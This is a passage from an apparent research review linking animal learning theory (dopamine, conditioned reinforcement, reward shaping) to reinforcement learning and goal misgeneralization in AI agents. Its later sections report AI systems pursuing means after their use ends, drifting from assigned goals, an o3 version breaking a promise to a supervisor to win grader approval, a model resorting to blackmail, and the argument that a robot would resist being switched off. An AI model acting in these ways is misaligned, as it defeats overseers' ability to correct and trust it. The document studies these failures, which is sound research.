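The broadest challenge came from *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022), which reported eleven tests on mice. They proposed that animals learn mainly by looking backwards. When something important happens, the animal checks which events come before it more often than chance would predict. In their account, dopamine signals that an event is important enough for the animal to learn its cause.

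In the simplest test, untrained mice got drops of sugar solution at random times, about twelve seconds apart on average. The first drops were the most surprising, so under the prediction-error account the dopamine response should have been largest at the start and then declined slightly, but it grew in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so the response did not grow simply because they were slow to find out that sugar was good.

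Two of the tests used a chain in which one cue led to a second cue and then to sugar. The dopamine responses to both cues grew together and separated later. Under temporal-difference learning, the response to the second cue should have grown first, because value passes back from the sugar to the second cue and only then to the first, as it did with the token. The researchers also suppressed dopamine neurons in some mice from the second cue until the reward. All of these mice learned and developed a dopamine response to the first cue, although on the standard account the suppression should have prevented learning.

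When the sugar was withheld (extinction), the mice stopped licking in anticipation, but the cue continued to trigger dopamine release long afterwards. In the worked example, by contrast, the token's value halves each time food fails to come, so its power should disappear along with the behaviour. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the mice still remembered that the cue had come before sugar, because that memory changes only when sugar arrives. The result does not show that the mice still wanted the cue, because nobody gave them a new way to obtain it.

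Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that a temporal-difference model with different assumptions about how animals divide time into states might fit their data. Other laboratories have produced evidence that favours prediction errors. Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues reported in 2022 that the dopamine response shifted gradually earlier, from the reward to the cue, as mice learned, whereas Jeong and colleagues saw no such shift.

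A later dispute concerns extra rewards that make a cue less informative. Qian and colleagues found that these rewards weakened mice's responses to the original cue more when they came without warning than when another cue announced them, and took this as evidence that animals predict forwards. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that the mice may have treated the two cues as similar. Every announced reward would then have strengthened the general lesson that cues come before rewards, which would have protected the response to the original cue. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* raises the possibility that anticipatory licking follows the dopamine response more closely than it follows the cue's value. If so, researchers who use licking to measure value may be measuring the wrong thing. But this idea has to explain why Jeong's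 mice stopped licking while their dopamine response continued.

In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) questioned a more basic assumption, that more pairings of a cue with a reward in a given time produce more learning. They paired a tone with sugar about once a minute for one group of mice and about once every ten minutes for another. The first group began to lick at the tone after 94 pairings on average, and the second after about nine. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 pairings in the first group and fewer than four in the second. Both groups took about the same total time to learn, so the extra pairings did not make the first group learn sooner.

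In the worked example, by contrast, each pairing closes half the gap between the token's value and the food's, however long the agent waits between trials. A programmer could make α depend on the time between rewards, but the basic theory doesn't imply that it should, whereas Jeong's model does. Cesarano explains that in Jeong's model, the memory linking an earlier event to a reward fades at a rate that depends on the interval between rewards. Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, likewise found that behaviour depends on how much a cue reveals about the timing of a reward, an idea close to Fantino's delay reduction.

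Dudhabhate and Costa think the field is probably moving towards either greatly improving the temporal-difference account or abandoning it. Many researchers still defend the account, and *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) treats dopamine as the clearest example of temporal-difference learning in the brain. The outcome matters for explaining why a rat works for a light, but it does not affect artificial agents with a critic, because their programmers make them learn from temporal-difference errors.

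### Value is different from reward

The critic's value for the token is a prediction of reward, so the agent cannot gain by getting the token over and over. Suppose that after trial 3 the agent could put the token back, return to the start and press again. Getting the token gives an error of 0.34, and going back gives an error of 0.9 × 0.45 − 0.88, or −0.47. The errors add up to −0.13, so the critic would discourage the round trip. If the programmer had made the token a reward worth 0.34, the agent could have gained by picking it up repeatedly.

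The difference matters because programmers often do reward useful steps. An agent that gets a reward only at the end of a long task may never reach the end by chance, and then it has no reward to learn from. Adding rewards along the way, which engineers call reward shaping, can make learning much faster.

A bicycle simulation from 1998 became the standard warning about shaping rewards. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, earning rewards as it headed towards the goal and losing nothing on the way back.

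Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a simpler version. An agent moves along a row of positions. It receives −1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal. The programmer adds 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back still earns −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. With unlimited time, it can earn more this way than by reaching the goal.

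### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to avoid this. The programmer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses reward when it moves back. In Klassen's example, suppose the potential rises by 3 with each position and there is no discounting. A step forward now earns 2, and a step back loses 4. Going forward and back loses 2 in total, as it did before the programmer added the potential.

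The same thing happens on any route. Suppose an agent goes from state 0 to state 1 to state 2. The added rewards, with the second one discounted, are

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) = γ²Φ₂ − Φ₀

The middle state's potential cancels out, as would that of every intermediate state on a longer route. If the potential is zero where the task ends, only −Φ₀ remains, which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore changes the total reward of every policy by the same amount, so the policy that was best without it is still best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of shaping reward can guarantee this in every environment.

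The method works for useful objects as well as distances. In one experiment Klassen describes, an agent had to pick up numbered flags in order and then go to a goal. The potential rose with each flag the agent collected, which gave it a reward for every step of the task. The agent learned faster, but collecting flags did not become an alternative to reaching the goal.

The formula for F is also the temporal-difference error without the reward r, if Φ is the critic's value function. This explains why a critic does not normally lead an agent to go in circles, because its signal is positive when the agent makes progress and negative when it goes back. Wiewiora (2011) proved that a learner that receives potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that receives no extra rewards but uses the potential as its initial estimate of value.

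### Rewarding a means by a twentieth

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how poor the results can be when a programmer treats value as reward. Their example has three states, called common, means and end. In the common state, the agent receives no reward, and each attempt to leave for the means state succeeds with a small probability ε. In the means state, the true reward is −1 per step, and the agent can stay or move on to the end state, which gives a large reward M. It then returns to the common state.

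Suppose M is 100 and ε is 1 in 100. An agent that always moves on spends about 100 steps in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. It earns 99 every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, which is the highest rate any agent can achieve.

Now suppose the programmer mistakenly gives the agent a reward of 5 for each step it spends at the means, a twentieth of the reward for the end. Moving on earns 105 every 102 steps, just over 1 per step, so the agent that maximizes this reward goes to the means and never leaves. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. The same thing happens for any M as long as ε is below 1/19.

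Marklund and colleagues' theorem makes this more general. They say that a reward function conflates reward and value if, apart from its scale and starting point, it equals

(1 − β)r + βV

Here r is the true reward, V is the value of each state under the best policy, and β is the degree of conflation, which is above 0 and at most 1. This β is not the policy's step size. For any fixed β, however small, the agent will stay at the means forever if M is large enough and ε is small enough. In the example with M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a β just over 0.02 is enough.

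In any one version of the example, a small enough β does no harm, so the theorem does not show that slight conflation ruins every task. The danger is greatest when an agent cannot often return to the end but can stay at a valuable means indefinitely.

It is also easy to conflate reward and value by accident. In a method that Paul Christiano and colleagues published in 2017, people watch pairs of short clips of an agent and choose the better one, and a program looks for a reward function that explains their choices. The method assumes that people judge only what happens in each clip. But someone who sees an agent about to reach a goal may prefer that clip because of what will happen next. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose in this way between single steps, and there are enough comparisons to connect all the states, the program learns the value function and uses it as the reward.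 With longer clips, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues reported that one of the agents they had trained with learned rewards climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Reaching the top was useful, but the agent could remain there indefinitely, and it apparently received learned reward for doing so.

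None of the animal experiments showed a means becoming an end in this way. The rats' cue lost its power when food stopped following it, but the top of the ladder kept giving reward, so extinction could not begin. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers only the three-state example and that real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The ladder is still good evidence that the problem can occur in practice.

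Using the same values as a potential would remove the incentive to stay at the top, because the agent would earn nothing more by doing so. Another solution would be to learn how much worse each action is than the best available one and use that as the reward. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues showed in 2024 that this reward, called the optimal advantage, preserves the best policy, but agents trained on learned approximations of it did poorly in several tasks.

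### Training without a critic

Language models write answers one small piece of text at a time, and during training a score often arrives only when the answer is complete. In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with proximal policy optimization, in which a critic estimates the likely final score after each piece of text. If a sentence raises this estimate, the error is positive and training strengthens that sentence. A promising step in a mathematical argument can therefore act as a conditioned reinforcer for what the model wrote just before it.

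In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization, which has no critic, and it used the method to train its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the program scores each one. It then gives every piece of text in answer i the same weight:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

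If two of eight answers are correct and score 1 while the others score 0, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every piece of text in a correct answer then gets a weight of 1.73 and every piece in a wrong answer gets −0.58, so a crucial step is reinforced no more than a pointless remark in the same correct answer.

Other developers also published methods without a critic in 2025. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, argued that a critic could be harmful because it would penalize a model for taking a wrong turn, even though the model can learn a lot from making a mistake and recovering. But in April 2025, ByteDance researchers reported better results on competition mathematics with a critic than with their own earlier method without one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reveal too little about how they train their leading models for outsiders to know which approach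 they use.

Without a critic, no intermediate step can be a conditioned reinforcer in the equations' sense, because the program never assigns it a value. Useful steps still get stronger, since they appear more often in answers that succeed. Suppose a model checks its work in 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. In the group of eight, the expected weights on checking add up to 2 × 0.8 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.4 × 0.58, or about 1.4. The expected weights on a remark equally common in correct and wrong answers add up to zero. Training therefore strengthens useful steps because they correlate with the final result, much as food might strengthen everything a rat did in the minute before the food arrived.

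The two methods differ most when reward stops. A critic that has learned to predict success produces negative errors when success no longer comes, and these weaken the behaviour, as they did with the token. In a group-relative method, if every answer scores zero, the average and every weight are also zero, so the scores don't change the policy. Training may include other terms that do, such as a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the model, but the missing reward produces no negative error to extinguish a step that has stopped being useful. The scores weaken such a step only if answers without it score better than answers with it.

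## Experiments on networks that pursue useful things after their use has ended

If a step is useful throughout training, nothing in training weakens the agent's tendency to take it, and the agent may keep taking it where it achieves nothing. Researchers have built several small artificial worlds to test whether this happens.

### More keys than chests

Matthew Barnett suggested one such world in 2019, and Langosco, Koch and colleagues built it for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). An agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. It picks up any key it reaches. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. The agent earns reward only by opening chests.

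The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, which delayed its reward. Occasionally it tried to reach the keys it already held, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode trying instead of opening the remaining chests.

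This resembles an extinction test for the surplus keys. But unlike a rat, the agent could not learn from the useless keys it had already picked up, because its network had fixed weights and no memory of earlier screens. Its persistence is therefore even weaker evidence of a motive than a rat's would be.

The test is also a little like a new-response test, since the agent had to find its way to keys in mazes it had never seen, which a memorized series of moves cannot explain. But heading for any key on the screen had been a good response throughout training, and the agent may have carried it over. It also chased the keys in its inventory, rather like a sign-tracking rat that gnaws a lever. A carried-over response would explain this too, whereas an agent trying to get more keys would have had no reason to do it.

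Langosco and colleagues report that the agent earned much less reward in the test mazes than in training, but they do not say how many surplus keys it collected. The drop is hard to interpret without knowing the maximum reward possible in the test mazes.

The researchers trained the agent with a critic, which may have learned to value picking up a key, making keys conditioned reinforcers during training. But a critic plays no part in choosing actions after training, and the policy can pursue something the critic does not value. The researchers showed this in CoinRun, a game in which an agent runs to the right, past obstacles, to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always beside the wall at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The critic assigned high values to the end of the level, and whether the coin was visible made no detectable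 difference to those values.

The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. In all 114 runs in which it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. An agent can therefore leave the state with the highest estimated value. The researchers did not make this comparison for keys, so the key-gathering doesn't show that the critic assigned value to keys.

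### Shields with no monsters

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, put agents in a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. An agent received a reward of 1 for each apple and −1 for running into a monster without a shield. If it had a shield, the collision destroyed the shield and the monster. Shields earned no reward of their own, so they were useful only while monsters remained.

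The researchers trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps, others on 100 and others on 200, then tested them on episodes of 200 steps. They trained ten agents for each length, discarded the best and the worst, and ran each of the remaining eight through 100 test episodes. Monsters were almost always present during the first 25 steps, but after that the trained agents had often destroyed them all.

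Only the agents trained on 25 steps kept favouring shields. They collected more shields and fewer apples than the agents trained on 200 steps, though they still collected some apples. Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, both of these groups picked up shields about as often as an agent that moved at random.

This is closer to a devaluation test, because destroying the monsters made shields worthless to the agent. The agents could see the whole grid, so they had the information they needed to stop. But those trained on 25-step episodes had hardly ever been in a grid without monsters, much as Balleine's full rats had not yet tasted the food on a full stomach. Agents trained on longer episodes had experience of such grids. The experiment did not include a new way to get shields, so it cannot distinguish a desire for shields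 from a tendency to walk towards them.

### How many useless keys an agent has to meet

If agents gather keys because they have never met a useless one, adding useless keys to training should prevent it. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how many are needed. Most of their training mazes had three keys and ten chests. A small share, from one in 100,000 to one in ten, had ten keys and three chests. They then tested the agents only in mazes with ten keys.

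With ordinary training, which draws mazes at random, agents kept putting keys first until the share of training mazes with surplus keys reached about 10%. This is probably because a rare mistake barely lowers the average reward. Suppose gathering surplus keys halves an agent's reward in the mazes that have them. If these make up one maze in a thousand, the agent loses only 0.05% of its reward overall, so training does little to correct the mistake.

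The alternative is to choose mazes by the agent's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible result:

regret = best possible return − the agent's return

In the example, regret is close to zero in most mazes but large in those with surplus keys, so a program that selects mazes for high regret will keep choosing those. The researchers proved that if an agent's worst-case regret is within a small amount ε of the lowest achievable, its return is within ε of the best possible for any mix of the available mazes. Ordinary training gives no such guarantee. If returns range from 0 to 1, an agent that always pursues the wrong thing can still come within ε of the best average return, as long as the mazes that expose the error make up no more than a share ε of training.

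The results for keys and chests depended on how the program measured regret. The most flexible method, ACCEL, stores the mazes with the highest regret and creates variations on them. When the researchers gave it the exact best return for each maze, its agents learned to open chests without wasting time on keys, even when only one training maze in 100,000 had surplus keys. Outside simple puzzles, though, the best possible return is usually unknown. When ACCEL instead used the highest return the agent had ever achieved in a maze, it did worse than ordinary training. Chests were rare in the mazes with surplus keys, so agents seldom did well there by chance, and the program underestimated how well they could do and therefore the regret.

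These results suggest that long experience with useful keys doesn't by itself make an agent pursue useless ones, since agents that met enough useless keys learned to leave them. But the researchers mixed the two kinds of maze from the start. In an extinction experiment, they would first train an agent until it gathered every key, and then measure how much more training it needed before it stopped.

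### A language model and a key with no door

Without any change to their weights, language models can repeat a step that is no longer useful. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples in which a computer asked for the values of two unknown letters and then evaluated an expression such as x + y − 3. When they gave it an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it still began with the question "What's 6?", although its instructions were to give the answer once it knew all the values. Gopher may have been copying the form of the examples, which always included questions.

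Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested whether a useless key would distract OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The model moved one square at a time through a maze presented as text. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model collected the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17 of 100 runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key.

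The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because about 97% of the model's moves were optimal, so it made few wrong ones, and in open space about half of all random moves bring a traveller closer to any given square. Another maze had two equally short routes to the goal, with a key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs with the key present and 76% in an identical maze without one. Its routes also differed considerably between the two mazes, but Arghal and colleagues do not report how often it took the key's route when the key was missing, so some of the 67% could reflect a preference for that side of the maze.

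None of the three tests quite fits this experiment, because the researchers did not train the model to use keys. The researchers suggest that it had learned from text about games to associate keys with progress. If so, keys had been useful in that text rather than in anything the model had done. The instructions also explained what keys and doors were for, which may have led the model to expect a door.

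### Profit for the time being

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) looked for early signs of "intrinsification", in which an AI system adopts a means as a permanent goal. They gave language models a means to pursue and then ended its usefulness. Each model managed a simulated investment fund with the stated goal of reducing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. But first it had to maximize profit, ignoring emissions, until the fund held $5 billion, because a larger fund could make bigger environmental investments. After that it had to sell its high-emission stocks and invest only to cut emissions. The model had to check for itself whether the fund had reached the target.

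The profit phase lasted up to 64 simulated quarters, and the researchers then observed the model for ten more. They compared it with a model that had pursued low emissions from the start, using two scores. The first was the difference in the share of available money each model put into low-emission stocks, so if the comparison model put in 80% and the tested model 60%, the score was 0.2. The second measured how much more of its final portfolio the tested model still held in the old profit-making stocks than the comparison model did. They ran each version 20 times.

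All four models did worse after longer profit phases, but by very different amounts. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always spent its money as instructed, and only occasionally kept a few old stocks after the longest phases. Claude 3.5 Haiku also spent its new money almost entirely as instructed, but kept more of its old stocks the longer the first phase lasted. GPT-4o drifted substantially on the longer versions, and GPT-4o mini did so after only 16 quarters. The models did even worse if they received emails and news articles favouring profit during the last ten quarters.

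This is a kind of devaluation by instruction, since profit lost its purpose once the fund reached its target. But no reward for profit had changed the models' weights, so any attachment to profit had to form within a single conversation. A model might also have kept pursuing profit because it had not noticed that the fund had reached $5 billion. And a model could fail to sell a stock without wanting profit, simply by doing nothing.

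Arike and colleagues tested three explanations for the drift, with the messages in favour of profit present each time:

- The instructions might have been too far back in the text. When a single message of the same length, made of one repeated word fragment, replaced the profit phase, drift was mostly much lower, so distance alone explains little.
- The models might have been imitating their own earlier actions. The researchers kept the messages the models had received in the profit phase but replaced all their replies with a meaningless sentence. The more often this sentence appeared, the worse the models later did at managing the fund.
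- Some models might have been better at reminding themselves of the final goal. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a history written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Sonnet drifted more when it continued one written by GPT-4o mini, but most of these differences were not statistically significant.

The second result helps most in deciding whether the models had come to want profit. A model that keeps producing nonsense because its earlier replies were nonsense has presumably not come to value nonsense. If imitating earlier replies can cause this, it can also cause a model to keep buying profitable stocks. The models most affected by the nonsense also tended to drift most in the original experiment, but most of these correlations were not significant either, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

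### Drifting on someone else's history

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models from 2025, which developers have since replaced. It also reversed the goals, so that models first cut emissions and then returned to profit. A model that leans towards environmental causes could therefore appear to stick to its assigned goal in one study but not in the other.

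When the first phase lasted 16 or 32 quarters, all the newer models recognized that the goal had changed, and most then followed the new goal closely. The main exceptions were Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The version of Sonnet that reasons at length before answering did well after 16 quarters but not after 32.

The models did much worse when they took over from GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini completed the first phase and the next ten quarters, drifting as it went, and a newer model then continued from its record for ten more. When the first phase lasted 16 quarters, only GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently corrected the portfolio completely, and when it lasted 32, only GPT-5.1 did. The other models usually put new money into profitable stocks but kept GPT-4o mini's environmental ones.

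These models had only read a record of another model pursuing low emissions and had never done so themselves, so their failure to sell cannot have come from growing attached to the means by using it. Some of the failure may have come from unclear instructions rather than drift. In a related test, GPT-5-mini left part of the portfolio unchanged until the instructions stated that "the entire budget" included stocks the fund already held, and then it followed the goal consistently.

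In another experiment, each model pursued profit for 15 quarters. The researchers then rewrote its original instructions to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Sonnet usually switched. Here the models were continuing their own actions, so this is stronger evidence that past behaviour can outweigh present instructions. But after the change they received messages containing arguments for profit, which may partly explain why two of them kept pursuing it.

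Menon and colleagues also had models sort patients in a simulated emergency room, where the final goal was to put insured patients first. After a first phase of 30 steps, all the models recognized the change of goal. When they continued from GPT-4o mini's record, only Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully. Reordering a queue is simpler than rebuilding a portfolio, which suggests that much of the drift in the trading experiments came from the difficulty of undoing earlier decisions.

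### A devaluation test for a model that has read about habits

A model whose weights change as it is trained by reward would allow a closer comparison with the experiments on rats. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose such an experiment in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* but have not run it. They ask whether an AI agent can help explain compulsive behaviour, in which people repeat an action despite its unwanted consequences.

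The experimenters would reward two identical copies of a language-model agent for responding to certain cues, training one briefly and the other at length. They would then make the reward worthless, either by telling the agents so or by setting it to zero in a separate phase. In that phase, they would have to present the worthless outcome without letting the agents work for it, or the procedure would amount to extinction. They would then test whether each copy still responded to the cues, without giving it any feedback to learn from.

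An agent that kept responding might have only a weak record of which response earns which outcome, or it might have too strong a link from the cue straight to the response. Schulz and Scheuber set out what each explanation predicts:

| Explanation | Effect of longer training | Knowledge of what each response earns | Effect of switching off the link from cue to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak control by goals | Little difference | Impaired | Agent still responds |
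| Excessive habit | Only the copy trained at length keeps responding | Intact | Agent stops responding |

A language model could produce the habit pattern without having formed a habit. The text it learned from includes descriptions of rats that, after long training, keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. If the model matches the experiment to those descriptions, it may reproduce the behavior they report in well-trained animals. Experiments on language models therefore need a control for this that experiments on rats do not.

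Schulz and Scheuber therefore add a "told copy", which is the same model before the reward training. The experimenters only describe the trained copy's history to it in words. If the told copy also keeps responding, a description can produce the same result as training. If only the trained copy does, training has had an effect that the description did not. The experimenters would first have to check that the told copy can use such a description in some other task, because a small model might ignore it.

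Models seem able to predict results of this kind from text. An earlier study reported that GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about traumatic events and fell after it read relaxation exercises. Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other developers how a person would score after reading the same texts, and all three predicted the size and direction of both changes. They also reviewed 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or produced comparable states in them, and found that none used a told copy.

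Switching off the link from cue to response is the most informative part of the design because it changes the network but leaves the model's input unchanged. Researchers can do this only if they can find that link and separate it from the parts of the network used to pursue goals.

Even a clear result would show only whether the agent had formed a habit. To find out whether it had come to want a cue for its own sake, the experimenters would need to add a new-response test like the one Parkinson and colleagues gave their rats, and let the agent learn from the result.

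## The argument from learning theory to drives in neural networks

Some AI safety researchers have used learning theory to argue that neural networks could acquire lasting drives for things that help with many tasks. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, give the example of money. Nobody is born wanting money, but having it usually goes with getting other things a person wants. They suggest that the brain comes to associate money with those things, until getting money is rewarding even for someone who has nothing to spend it on, a process they call intrinsification. Reinforcement learning also makes a network repeat what has led to reward, so if some condition often accompanies success, the network might come to seek that condition for its own sake.

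They apply the same idea to power. An agent that repeatedly found that more power helped it finish its tasks might start to seek power in general, including kinds that don't help with its current task. They call their discussion of how goals change the most speculative part of their overview.

This argument differs from a better-known one about power. Stuart Russell pointed out that a robot told to fetch coffee can't fetch it if someone switches the robot off, so it has a reason to prevent that. The reason does not depend on how the robot was trained, and it disappears once the coffee has arrived. If staying on had been intrinsified, the robot would keep trying to stay on afterwards.

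The argument from learning theory has four premises:

1. Training on many tasks reinforces getting the same few means, such as information, access, money or tools.
2. The network comes to seek these means across situations, as animals work for a generalized conditioned reinforcer.
3. It keeps seeking them where they no longer help with the task.
4. What keeps it going is a motive that can produce new behaviour, rather than a habit.

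A network that asks for access to a database only when it needs the data satisfies at most the first two, and is just doing its job competently. One that keeps asking out of habit also satisfies the third, but it will probably get stuck if its usual way of asking stops working.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite experiments in which receiving money activated people's reward systems much as pleasant tastes and smells do. This suggests that money is a conditioned reinforcer, but it is weak evidence that people want money for itself. The participants could still spend the money, so they may have wanted it only for what it could buy. When hyperinflation left German banknotes worthless in 1923, people soon stopped wanting to hold them.

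### Do many tasks reward the same things?

Rewarding an outcome can strengthen the means of achieving it. OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable objects. The hiders earned reward only for staying hidden, but they learned to build shelters. However, this was one game, and the first premise requires that many tasks strengthen the same means.

Developers now train language-model agents on enough tasks to make that plausible. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, puts the number of training environments at about a million. Many of these tasks involve searching files, running programs or looking things up, so getting information probably helps in a large share of them.

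More varied training may also favour strategies that work across environments over narrow ones. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues predict this effect when the amount of computing stays the same. They also present a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 training attempts, divided equally among ten tasks. A trick that works in only one task has 10,000 chances to earn reward. If the attempts are divided equally among 10,000 tasks instead, the trick has ten chances. A strategy that helps with every task has 100,000 chances in both cases.

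*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model of reward-seeking, in which a network reasons about what will earn reward instead of just doing what has earned it. Even if such reasoning is very rare at the start, enough variety can make it dominant by the end. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor. The model makes simple assumptions, and the numbers for a real network could be very different.

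Both works use reward-seeking as their main example. Whether their reasoning extends to access or money depends on whether the network treats different forms of each as the same thing. The pigeons' token was the same white light whether they later exchanged it for food or water. A password, a paid account and a colleague's permission all give access but have little else in common. If the network learns a separate routine for each, more variety will divide the reinforcement among those routines, as it does among narrow tricks. Language models are more likely than maze-running agents to treat the three alike, because people write about them in similar terms.

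### From useful everywhere to sought everywhere

Skinner thought generalized reinforcers were special because they resist satiation, but networks don't satiate on anything. The second premise therefore needs another justification for networks, and the most obvious is similarity. If searching for information has led to reward in thousands of situations, a new situation will probably resemble one of them, and the network may search there too. But this could be ordinary generalization, which doesn't require the network to want information.

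Even for pigeons, a token with more uses was not always a stronger reinforcer. They worked harder for tokens they could exchange only for food than for tokens they could exchange for either food or water.

One experiment suggests that reward can give an arbitrary object a more general kind of value inside a network. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, describes how Han and colleagues trained a small language model to move through a maze of emojis, in which one emoji brought a reward and another a penalty. The researchers chose emojis with no good or bad associations. They compared the network's internal activity on routes ending at the rewarded emoji with its activity on routes ending at the penalized one. The pattern for the rewarded emoji also tended to appear when the model answered unrelated questions correctly, such as mathematics problems, and the pattern for the penalized emoji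 tended to appear when it failed. When the researchers strengthened the rewarded emoji's pattern, the model became more confident in its answers and refused less often. The same intervention also worked in a copy that had not been trained on the maze, so training had apparently connected the emojis to a distinction the network already made.

A generalized reinforcer would need roughly this kind of shared pattern. But the good emoji brought reward directly, so it was not a means to anything. A closer test would use an emoji that brought no reward itself and was useful only for reaching the good one. Williams also finds little evidence that such internal states make models seek more of anything. In a separate study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, strengthening either a "happy" or a "sad" pattern made the model less likely to resort to blackmail, so the effect did not depend on whether the pattern was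 pleasant or unpleasant.

Researchers could test the second premise by training a network to seek a means in some areas and checking whether it does the same in others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI have used this design for beneficial traits, such as truthfulness and awareness of risk, with training situations from health, science and education. Training a network to ask for more access, for example, instead of to be truthful would test whether networks come to seek access generally.

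### What reward strengthens

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2022 essay called *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* that although reward gives a network direction as it learns, the network does not necessarily want reward or value other things only as ways to get it. Eric Drexler had made a similar point in 2019.

In Turner's example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is processing information about rubbish and bins at those moments, so the button strengthens the computations that deal with them. Suppose the robot later learns what the button does and is able to press it. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, but nothing in its training has made it care about that, so it has no reason to press the button.

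Turner's argument is compatible with networks wanting means. If the robot usually had to fetch a key to open the bin, reward would have strengthened whatever made it fetch the key, which could have been "fetch the key" or "fetch the key if the bin is locked". As long as the bin was always locked, both would have earned the same reward, so we can't tell from the training record alone which one the robot learned. Turner and Quintin Pope developed this into what they call shard theory, in which reinforcement builds up many separate influences on behaviour, each active in situations like those that formed it. On that view, a network could acquire a lasting pull towards keys that is strong in some situations and absent in others.

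Turner also did not show that networks cannot come to want reward. If a network already represents the person or process scoring it, and thinking about the score helps it score well, training will strengthen those thoughts too.

### Approval in place of means

Recent experiments suggest that this can happen. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models aim at the approval of their grader, the automated process that scores their answers. A model that wants approval behaves the same as one that wants to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, so the researchers had to separate the two motives.

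They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other read the reverse. The difference in behaviour between the copies measures how far the model sides with the grader:

grader gap = rate of the behaviour when the grader favours it − rate when the grader opposes it

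The developer's preference is always the opposite of the grader's. This matters because a single set of articles about honesty could make a model more honest just by mentioning it.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, and then could not finish its task without the tool. The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a run of reinforcement learning without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had read that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if it had read that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. Across 14 coding tests, the models' tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, while their preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little.

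The method also worked on models whose leanings the researchers had reason to know. After gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, was trained to cheat on tests, it had a grader gap of 86 points on one coding habit, compared with 33 points for the ordinary version.

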